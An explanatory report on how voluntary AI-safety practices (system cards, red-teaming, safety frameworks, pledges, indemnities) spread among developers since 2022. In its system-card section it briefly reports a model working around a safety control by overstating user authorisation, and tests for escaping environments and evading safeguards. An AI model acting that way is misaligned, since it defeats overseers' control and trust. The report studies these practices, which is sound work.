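# Voluntary Practices Among AI Developers Since 2022: How They Spread and Whether They Lasted

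## Voluntary practice, pledge and law

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most of the others also work in the United States or China. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these companies adopted several safety practices that the law in most of their home countries did not require. They published system cards, which report a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. They invited outsiders to try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things, which the industry calls external red-teaming. Some set up bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who privately report flaws. Many began to label the images, sound and text that their systems generate. They also wrote safety frameworks, which are public policies on which dangerous capabilities they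 test for and what they will do if they find them.

A company may test a model by choice, because it pledged to, or because the law requires it. The difference tends to show only when testing becomes inconvenient.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce an unrefined "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they reward some outputs and penalise others, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. Finally, they release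 the system, and afterwards they monitor and update it.

Outside testing can begin well before a model is finished. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 external red-teamers with backgrounds in 29 countries several months of access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

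Red-teamers' findings matter only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes starting with evaluations that the company can run on many models and that measure rough proxies for danger. To judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company also weighs slower evidence, including expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations. Under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders then recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders supply evidence but have no vote in this process.

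Developers tend to publish documents about a model around the day they release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, covers biological and chemical risks, hacking ability and the automation of AI research, and includes findings from METR, an outside group that evaluates models. Both names refer to the same model. Anthropic offered Fable, which had stricter safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos, which had looser ones, only to people and organisations it had vetted. So "release" can mean several things for one model, and a practice may apply to one version but hardly at all to another.

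Unlike documents, labels have to be added each time the system produces something, so developers build labelling into the product and leave it running. A label can be a watermark, which is a signal built into generated content that software can detect later, or metadata, which is information attached to the file. Bengio and colleagues note that people can forge or remove both.

Internal deployment and open-weight release both complicate this sequence. A company may use a model for real work before any customer sees it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. A system card published on release day provides no information during the preceding weeks of internal use. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters. The developer cannot recall the model,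 and users can remove its safeguards more easily, so the developer has to complete any testing it means to do before release.

### Practice, pledge, standard and statute

What firms do in practice can differ greatly from what they pledge to do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model) was 17%.

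That last figure needs careful interpretation because the scores depend on what companies disclose, and a firm could guard its weights well without disclosing how. But outsiders can hardly hold a firm to a pledge if they cannot see whether the firm is keeping it. A firm can also follow a practice for years without promising to, and can then stop without breaking its word.

Pledges also differ in how easily the firm can change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, "a voluntary framework", and put new versions into effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. It publishes marked-up comparisons of the versions but needs no outsider's consent to change the policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists this ability to revise commitments unilaterally among the main weaknesses of voluntary commitments. Other pledges specify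 conditions under which the firm may change them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise.

A promise to a government is probably more awkward to rewrite than a company's own policy. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and none of them can change the text alone. But no court can enforce the commitments as a contract or a law.

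A technical standard, written by a standards body, describes how to do a task in enough detail that different organisations can do it the same way. Unlike a pledge, it involves no promise. ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI within an organisation, is the usual example. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) groups standards with certification programmes and statements of principle as "soft law", which shapes conduct without legally binding anyone. Soft law on AI has grown faster than hard law, and its many instruments now overlap and compete. A firm can also follow a standard loosely. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, which is much weaker than having an auditor certify that the company meets the standard.

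A statute such as SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, binds everyone it covers, whether or not they signed anything. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains, companies still design their own risk management under SB 53, but they must disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the power to check their claims. The statute thus incorporates much of what firms were already doing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a voluntary pledge and a statute. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must still comply with the AI Act, the EU law it helps them follow.

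OpenAI sets out its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and it maintains the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which in places goes further than the law. Anthropic used both kinds of document for its September 2026 system card, judging the model's risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", so a single card can be partly required by law and partly voluntary.

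### Three tests for a norm

A practice is a voluntary norm if several rival firms follow it, leaving it out draws criticism, and no law binding the firm required it at the time. The second condition excludes practices that companies happen to share without anyone expecting it of them. Legally required behavior can also be a norm, such as stopping at a red light, but including it here would make it impossible to tell whether a firm was responding to its peers or to the law.

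Publishing a system card passes the test. Bengio and colleagues call it "common practice" to publish the results of pre-release tests in one. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a system card. In April, Fortune (2025) reported critics' claims that the company had broken its public commitments. In August, 60 British lawmakers made much the same charge in an open letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). When the model launched, California had not yet passed SB 53, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not begun to apply.

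Google's critics had other reasons to complain besides the missing report. Google had pledged at the White House to publish such reports, so they were also objecting to a broken promise, and it is hard to say how strongly they would have objected otherwise. PauseAI, the group that published the letter, campaigns against rapid AI development and would probably have found fault anyway. Still, it seems unlikely that 60 legislators would have signed a letter about a missing system card in 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field knew what one was.

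Disclosing training data is still a demand from critics rather than a norm among AI developers. Researchers have complained for years that they cannot learn what went into the leading models, but Bengio and colleagues find that companies usually limit what they share about their datasets, with a few highly transparent exceptions. Disclosure may become a norm later, but a law requiring it would not make it one until most developers complied.

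Some practices are hard to classify as norms. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracks how 13 organisations publicly document their models' impacts after release, and describes progress as uneven. Whether this is a weak norm or no norm at all is unclear, because "several rival firms" doesn't specify how many, and the answer depends partly on which firms count as rivals. If the leading American developers all follow a practice and the leading Chinese ones do not, it may be a norm in one market but not in the other.

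### A date and a country

Whether a practice counts as voluntary under the legal test depends on the country and the date. In 2023 and 2024 the United States had no general law on frontier models. Contract law, criminal law, negligence law and other ordinary law still applied, but none of it required developers to publish system cards or invite red-teamers. China had binding rules on public generative AI services from August 2023. Assessing a chatbot's safety before launch could therefore be voluntary for a company in San Francisco but legally required for one in Beijing. Counting both companies as followers of a voluntary norm would overstate how far the norm had spread.

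Some of what Chinese firms do is voluntary rather than compliance with the law. Zhipu AI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments, and Bengio and colleagues record that an industry alliance in China released safety pledges by 17 companies in December 2024. Whether a practice was voluntary depends on the rules that applied to that firm, on that subject, at the time.

The relevant law can come from outside the country where a firm has its headquarters. OpenAI is based in California but writes documents to satisfy European law because it offers its models in Europe.

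Whether a practice is voluntary can depend on its date, because the law now requires some of what developers used to do by choice. A model card that a Californian developer published in 2024 was voluntary, but the same card in 2026 might be published partly to comply with SB 53, California's AI law. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The law requires developers to report serious incidents but, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, gives the state no authority over deployment. Under that law, a Californian developer that holds back a worrying model still does so voluntarily.

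The date a firm adopted a practice does not show why it did so, though. A firm that expects a law next year may adopt the practice this year, to shape the rule or to get used to it. Its conduct counts as voluntary under the three tests, and that classification seems right, but adoption in anticipation of a law is weaker evidence that the firm would have kept up the practice if the law had never come.

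### What a practice can cost

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). "Cost" can mean delay, lost sales, disclosure to rivals, legal exposure or staff time, and a firm that readily accepts one of these may resist another.

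Delay is the most visible burden of voluntary practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (the reward-and-penalty part of post-training) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. A firm that waits alone may lose customers to a less cautious one, but if all the leading firms wait two weeks, none falls far behind the others.

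A firm can also lose sales without delaying anything, by refusing to sell something customers want. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it acknowledged that its filters would still block some harmless or borderline requests, because it wanted a wider safety margin around the model's hacking abilities. Some people whose requests were blocked presumably took their business elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. He is describing his own company, but such losses are plausible.

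Whether disclosure to rivals hurts a firm depends on what the firm discloses. Amodei wants competitors to copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and this is part of his case for the company's existence. But Bengio and colleagues accept that firms have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and a competitive advantage. They add that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

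At that point disclosure shades into legal exposure, since a published list of sources is a gift to anyone preparing a copyright claim. Safety documents carry a similar risk. Victims of AI harms find it hard to trace the damage to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. It follows that a developer which does publish, and which admits to a known weakness, makes a future plaintiff's job easier. (Whether courts would treat an honest system card as evidence of care or of fault remains unclear.)

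Coordination between developers raises a separate legal problem. AI executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaching American antitrust law (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). A firm that publishes a system card on its own does not run this risk.

Staff time attracts less attention than the other costs. OpenAI calls third-party evaluations "resource-intensive". In November 2026 it began what it calls embedded assessments with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for resolving disputes. OpenAI staff have to run each of these. A developer with thousands of employees can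 absorb such work more easily than one with fifty, but at either, the next model can take longer if an engineer spends a month with outside assessors instead of training it.

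## How a practice spreads from one developer to the others

A developer that adopts a practice despite its drawbacks usually has an outside reason. A rival may have published a version that is easy to copy, or a government, trade body, journalist, customer or new employee may be asking for the practice. Most practices have spread through several of these channels at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one mattered.

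### From a first example to a government pledge

A practice is easiest to copy when another firm has already written a version of it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents tied safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. Three months is a short time to write such a document from scratch, so OpenAI may well have started before it saw Anthropic's policy. But after Anthropic's policy came out, OpenAI no longer had to persuade anyone that publishing such a document was normal.

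On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which gathered several existing practices into one list. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Some of the later signatories, such as Palantir, were not frontier developers.

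The September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, left companies room on every item.

| Item | What companies promised | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To test models, with outside experts, for misuse, social harms and national security risks | How many outsiders, for how long, and what result should stop a release |
| 2. Information sharing | To set up or join a forum for shared safety standards | Whether the forum exchanges information about dangers, which it "can" do |
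| 3. Security | To protect unreleased model weights against theft and insiders | How strong the protection must be, beyond "appropriately secure" |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | To offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | Which flaws qualify |
| 5. Labelling | To mark generated sound and images, and provide a tool that detects them | When to start, and what to do about text |
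| 6. Public reports | To report the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model | When to publish, and which dangerous abilities it is "responsible" to disclose |
| 7. Research | To prioritise research on bias, privacy and other social risks | How much money or staff to spend |
| 8. Social benefit | To support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer | Almost everything |

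The list was also limited in scope, because any item that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the best model the company already had. A company could therefore launch a weaker model without red-teaming it or publishing a report, and still keep its promises. The sixth item's lack of a deadline also matters in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a company that publishes its report weeks after launch can still say that it published one.

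The fourth item's loose wording arguably allowed companies to run narrow bounty programmes. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, thought even a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied.

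The commitments were vague, presumably in part because seven competitors and a government had to accept the same text. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He could not revoke the commitments, because they were the companies' own promises, but the administration that had asked for them was gone. Their text remains in the archived copy of the Biden White House website. In March 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its own website. After the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, the company said it still stood by them. It is debatable whether the commitments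 have since lapsed on their own terms, because California's SB 53 covers some of the same issues, such as public reporting, but not others, such as bug bounties.

### Trade bodies, critics, customers and staff

The second White House item called for a forum, and four of the signatories founded one within a week. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). They wanted to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and academics, and support the use of AI on large social problems. They planned an advisory board and invited other frontier developers to join. Amazon and Meta did so in May 2024.

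A trade body such as the Frontier Model Forum can turn one firm's practice into a description of what competent firms do. In November 2024 the Forum published a brief on the components of a safety framework, six months after sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to write one. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. A description of good practice can also help with lobbying, because it gives legislators a standard to copy that the trade body's members already meet.

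Journalists and scorecard compilers can embarrass firms that leave out a practice, and a pledge gives them a standard to measure those firms against. In the summer of 2024, Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, although the White House pledge specifically mentioned self-replication. Meta replied that it assessed models for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor, but the inquiry apparently led to no new test. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders did not know what companies looked for in red-teaming or what they found.

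Customers can put pressure on developers by declining to buy. On 7 September 2023, after some commercial customers asked whether its AI products were safe to use, Microsoft promised to defend them against copyright claims. Rivals soon made similar promises.

Staff who change jobs may carry practices with them, but this channel is the hardest to document. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. People who make such moves surely bring a sense of how a launch should go. Their moves are public, but which habits they brought with them is mostly guesswork.

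### Two theories of why organisations copy one another

Organisations in the same field tend to become more alike, even while their managers try to change them. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) attributes this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who cannot tell what works copy an organisation that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to job.

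If this is right, a developer that relies on the government or a few large companies for its revenue will adopt the practices those customers want. Firms will copy one another most where the science is least settled, as in model testing, which the White House text described as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Documents from different firms will also look more alike as safety staff move between them. But these pressures can spread a practice whether or not it works. A firm can copy a poor test as easily as a good one, so similarity among system cards is weak evidence that the tests in them are good.

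In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread among states. Committed campaigners, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few leading states, usually through some organisation. Once enough states have joined, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades". Other states then adopt it quickly, even without a campaign at home, because their leaders want to gain legitimacy, fit in or be well thought of. In the last stage, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

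Women's suffrage was one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted it, and that some countries matter more than others. A country is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that country.

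For AI developers, this implies slow adoption, then a rush that includes firms under little direct pressure, then habit. The White House list grew from seven companies to fifteen in two months, which looks a little like a rush, although the government was recruiting signatories throughout. The way Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 shows that habit had not yet set in.

The theory is hard to apply to such a small group. If there are a dozen frontier developers, a third of them is only four firms, and one critical firm can matter more than the number that have adopted a practice. The treaty banning landmines spread widely even though the United States refused to join. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, every developer able to build it is critical, and a practice may achieve little if one of them doesn't adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink also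 admitted that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it, so their account is easier to apply in hindsight.

### Responsible Care and the problem of sanctions

In the chemical industry, researchers could measure whether firms that signed a code then behaved better. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the American industry's trade association created in October 1989. The industry's reputation had fallen sharply after several accidents, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company also hurt the reputation of more careful firms.

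The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme, which included ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These described what firms should do but set no targets for pollution levels. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

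King and Lenox had unusually good data, because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the federal government. They used reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members, and by 1996 there were 160. A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity before adding up a facility's emissions, E. They then estimated the emissions, E*, that they would expect from a facility with s employees in the same sector and year:

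E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

The coefficients α, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting this curve to all the plants in that sector and year. The difference E − E*, put on a standard scale, shows whether a plant is dirtier or cleaner than comparable plants. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each firm's plants, giving more weight to larger ones, and checked whether the firm's average improved from year to year.

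The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than their peers, and after joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that membership made firms worse is therefore weak, and none of the models showed that it made them better.

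Over the same period, the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members reduced their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their initial emissions look higher by comparison.

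King and Lenox's main explanation is opportunism. After an accident, a firm could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, even if it had not, as long as outsiders could not tell. They concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". A trade association is badly placed to impose them, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. The American nuclear industry's own safety body seems to have done better, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a plant.

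The chemical industry eventually changed the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King later argued that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need impartial checks on compliance.

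On this account, AI pledges should attract the most prominent firms and some of the weakest performers, and signing should not by itself improve anyone's conduct. These predictions would be very hard to check. Chemical plants report their emissions in pounds to a government agency under common rules, whereas AI developers mostly design their own safety tests and choose which results to publish. As a result, nobody can yet compare how safe a developer's models are with how safe they would be expected to be for a developer of its size.

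### Promises to cover copyright claims

The practice of indemnifying customers, which means promising to cover their legal losses, spread quickly among AI vendors without a pledge, summit or scorecard to prompt it. A business that publishes text or images from an AI system risks a lawsuit if the output copies protected work. Most vendors at first disclaimed all responsibility for this, but within about six months seven of them offered an indemnity.

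Proskauer's *OpenAI's "Copyright Shield" Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-created Content* traces most of the sequence in which AI developers began to indemnify users against intellectual property claims. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was first in June 2022, but it covered only programmers who switched on a filter against code that matched public code. Adobe followed in June 2023 and Shutterstock in July, both for image generators. Microsoft covered its paid Copilot assistants on 7 September, and IBM covered its watsonx platform on 28 September. Google announced its indemnity on 12 October, and OpenAI did so in November. On 19 December, Anthropic published terms that protected its business customers from 1 January 2024.

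In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar (2023) wrote that customers were asking whether they could use Copilot's output without worrying about copyright claims, and that the company wanted to give them a straightforward yes. Once Microsoft had made this commitment, any rival selling to the same companies needed an answer to the same question. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account well, since the vendors depended on these buyers and could copy one another's terms.

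The promises were also fairly cheap to make. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that copyright lawsuits over generative AI had generally targeted the companies that owned the systems, not individual users. The vendors also limited their exposure. Microsoft's customers had to keep its content filters on and could not try to produce infringing material, Google excluded intentional infringement, and OpenAI excluded free ChatGPT users. According to Justia's *Google Provides Two-Part Indemnity for Generative AI*, Google said that one of its two indemnities, for claims about its training data, made explicit a protection it had always provided.

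Not every vendor followed in offering indemnity. Midjourney, which trained its image generator on material scraped from the web, offers none. Adobe could offer it with more confidence because it trained its own generator largely on licensed stock images.

An indemnity also avoids the weakness that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care. The developer's announcement becomes a term in a contract, and a customer whose vendor refuses to pay will notice and can sue. Safety practices rarely have anyone who would notice a broken commitment and could enforce it. If a model helps a stranger plan an attack, the victims are unlikely to be the developer's customers, and a company buying a chatbot for its call centre has little commercial reason to ask how thoroughly the developer tested for that risk. Customer demand can therefore spread a practice very fast, but mainly when the practice protects the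 customer.

Copyright claims have since become much more expensive. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had used, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Anthropic's IPO in November made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

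The settlement did not test the indemnities, however, because Anthropic was paying for its own conduct and no customer's output was at issue. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites.

Contracts provide better evidence, and it is mixed. Microsoft extended its promise in November 2023 to businesses using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and the promise was still in place three years later. But 何 (2026), relaying a Startup Fortune report in *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款*, describes many suppliers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) as quietly narrowing theirs. Some cover only infringement the supplier knew about, and a customer can hardly ever prove that the supplier knew. Others define the product to exclude the training data, the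 weights or the output, where most of the copyright risk lies. Small suppliers often argue that they cannot vouch for a model somebody else trained. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common these terms are, but a start-up that builds on an agent sold under them may have no protection when a copyright owner sues.

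## System cards

Developers write system cards about their own models. A card gives readers no contractual claim against anyone, so if it is late, thin or wrong, they can do little except complain in public. But anyone can see whether a card exists and when it was published, so system cards have left a clearer record than most voluntary practices.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that anyone who released a trained model should attach a short document called a model card. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, set out nine sections for the card, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. The paper gave sample cards for a program that detects smiling faces and one that scores online comments for toxicity. Each card broke down the model's errors by group, because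 a classifier that does well on average can still do badly for one group of people.

That design suits a model built for one task. A model that can write essays can also write phishing emails, so no single error rate describes it, and the harm it does depends partly on the filters and usage rules around it. In April 2022, OpenAI therefore published a document with a wider scope, a system card for its image generator, DALL-E 2. The card covered the filters on training data and prompts, the limits on who could use the preview, and the work of outside red-teamers. It also covered the model's biases, such as drawing builders as men and flight attendants as women.

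OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023. It was about 60 pages long and set the pattern for later cards. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI showed answers from an early version beside answers from the launch version, so readers could see what safety training had changed. Anthropic, Google and Meta published cards or similar documents later that year.

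As system cards came to include more danger tests, their sections on training data shrank. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, the hardware and the makeup of its training data, and cards have hardly improved on this since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" but names none. Anthropic went a little further in its September 2026 card, which explains how its web crawler treats sites that ask not to be copied, but the card still calls the data mixture proprietary. Modern cards contain much more information than the 2019 design did about what a model might do, but less about what went into it.

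### How developers make a card

During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test several of them. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone got past them. Unless otherwise noted, the card's figures come from the final snapshot. OpenAI runs its tests of harmful requests without the filters used in the finished product. The scores therefore measure the model's own behaviour, and users should see fewer bad answers than the scores suggest.

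Many of the tests are fixed sets of prompts that software can grade, but others need people. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours for a research task, such as one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages of the card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who reads most major cards in full and publishes long commentaries on them.

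Developers also draw on their own staff's use of a model. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around a safety control in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such findings probably reflect real conditions better than results from a prompt set, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

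Writing a system card brings together people who normally work apart. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes engineers who care most about performance, safety teams who care about risk and communications staff who manage the message. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, though it says outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. The chapter of Anthropic's card on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Company leaders decide whether to launch, and no outsider has to approve the card's wording.

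System cards usually have to be ready on launch day, so some contain mistakes. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day it removed a quotation it had attributed to the new model, because an older model had produced it. Anthropic also corrected the card for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but did not correct the model's scores on a health test, which it had misconfigured, until 22 September.

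Change logs at the front of the cards list these corrections as well as additions. By the end of September, OpenAI had added appendices to the GPT-6 Astra card covering two smaller models and a new line of always-on agents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its recent cards, lists several similar addenda, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra. A citation that gives only a card's title may therefore refer to text that has since changed.

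A card can also come out before most people can use the model. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it had limited access to a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, and the public could not use the model during the two weeks between them.

### Five developers' cards compared

Anthropic and OpenAI published their September 2026 system cards two days apart. The table of contents in Anthropic's card runs to page 210. *Model Cards*, Free Systems' online index of 28 models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000 words.

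According to the page numbers in the two tables of contents, Anthropic gave 49 pages to alignment, including how well the model could evade its safeguards. OpenAI gave 51 pages to alignment and monitorability, which is how well people or software can follow what the model is doing from its written reasoning. The companies differed more on harmful requests, to which Anthropic gave 18 pages and OpenAI six. Anthropic also gave 27 pages to the model's own welfare, a subject Mitchell and her colleagues surely did not have in mind, and 40 to ordinary abilities such as coding.

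Both companies named outside evaluators in their cards. Anthropic's card included findings from METR. OpenAI's had separate sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test their defences.

Comparing all five leading American developers means using system cards published at different times. The table's entries for Google, Meta and xAI are based on descriptions in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

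| Developer | Card | Published | Some of what it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By 11 November 2026 | Biology exercises, escapes from test environments, honesty, METR's and UK AISI's findings |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | Hacking, biological and self-improvement abilities, UK AISI's findings |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Changes in refusals and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro |
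| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Late 2025 | Malicious requests in several languages, and a correction to an earlier report |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | Hacking, weapons and child-safety tests, compared with Llama 3.3 |

The two November cards were prompt. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, the same date as on the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced those models on 9 November, and Mowshowitz had published his commentary on their card by 11 November. The other three developers have documented newer models than those in the table. Free Systems includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, both from September 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.6, from August.

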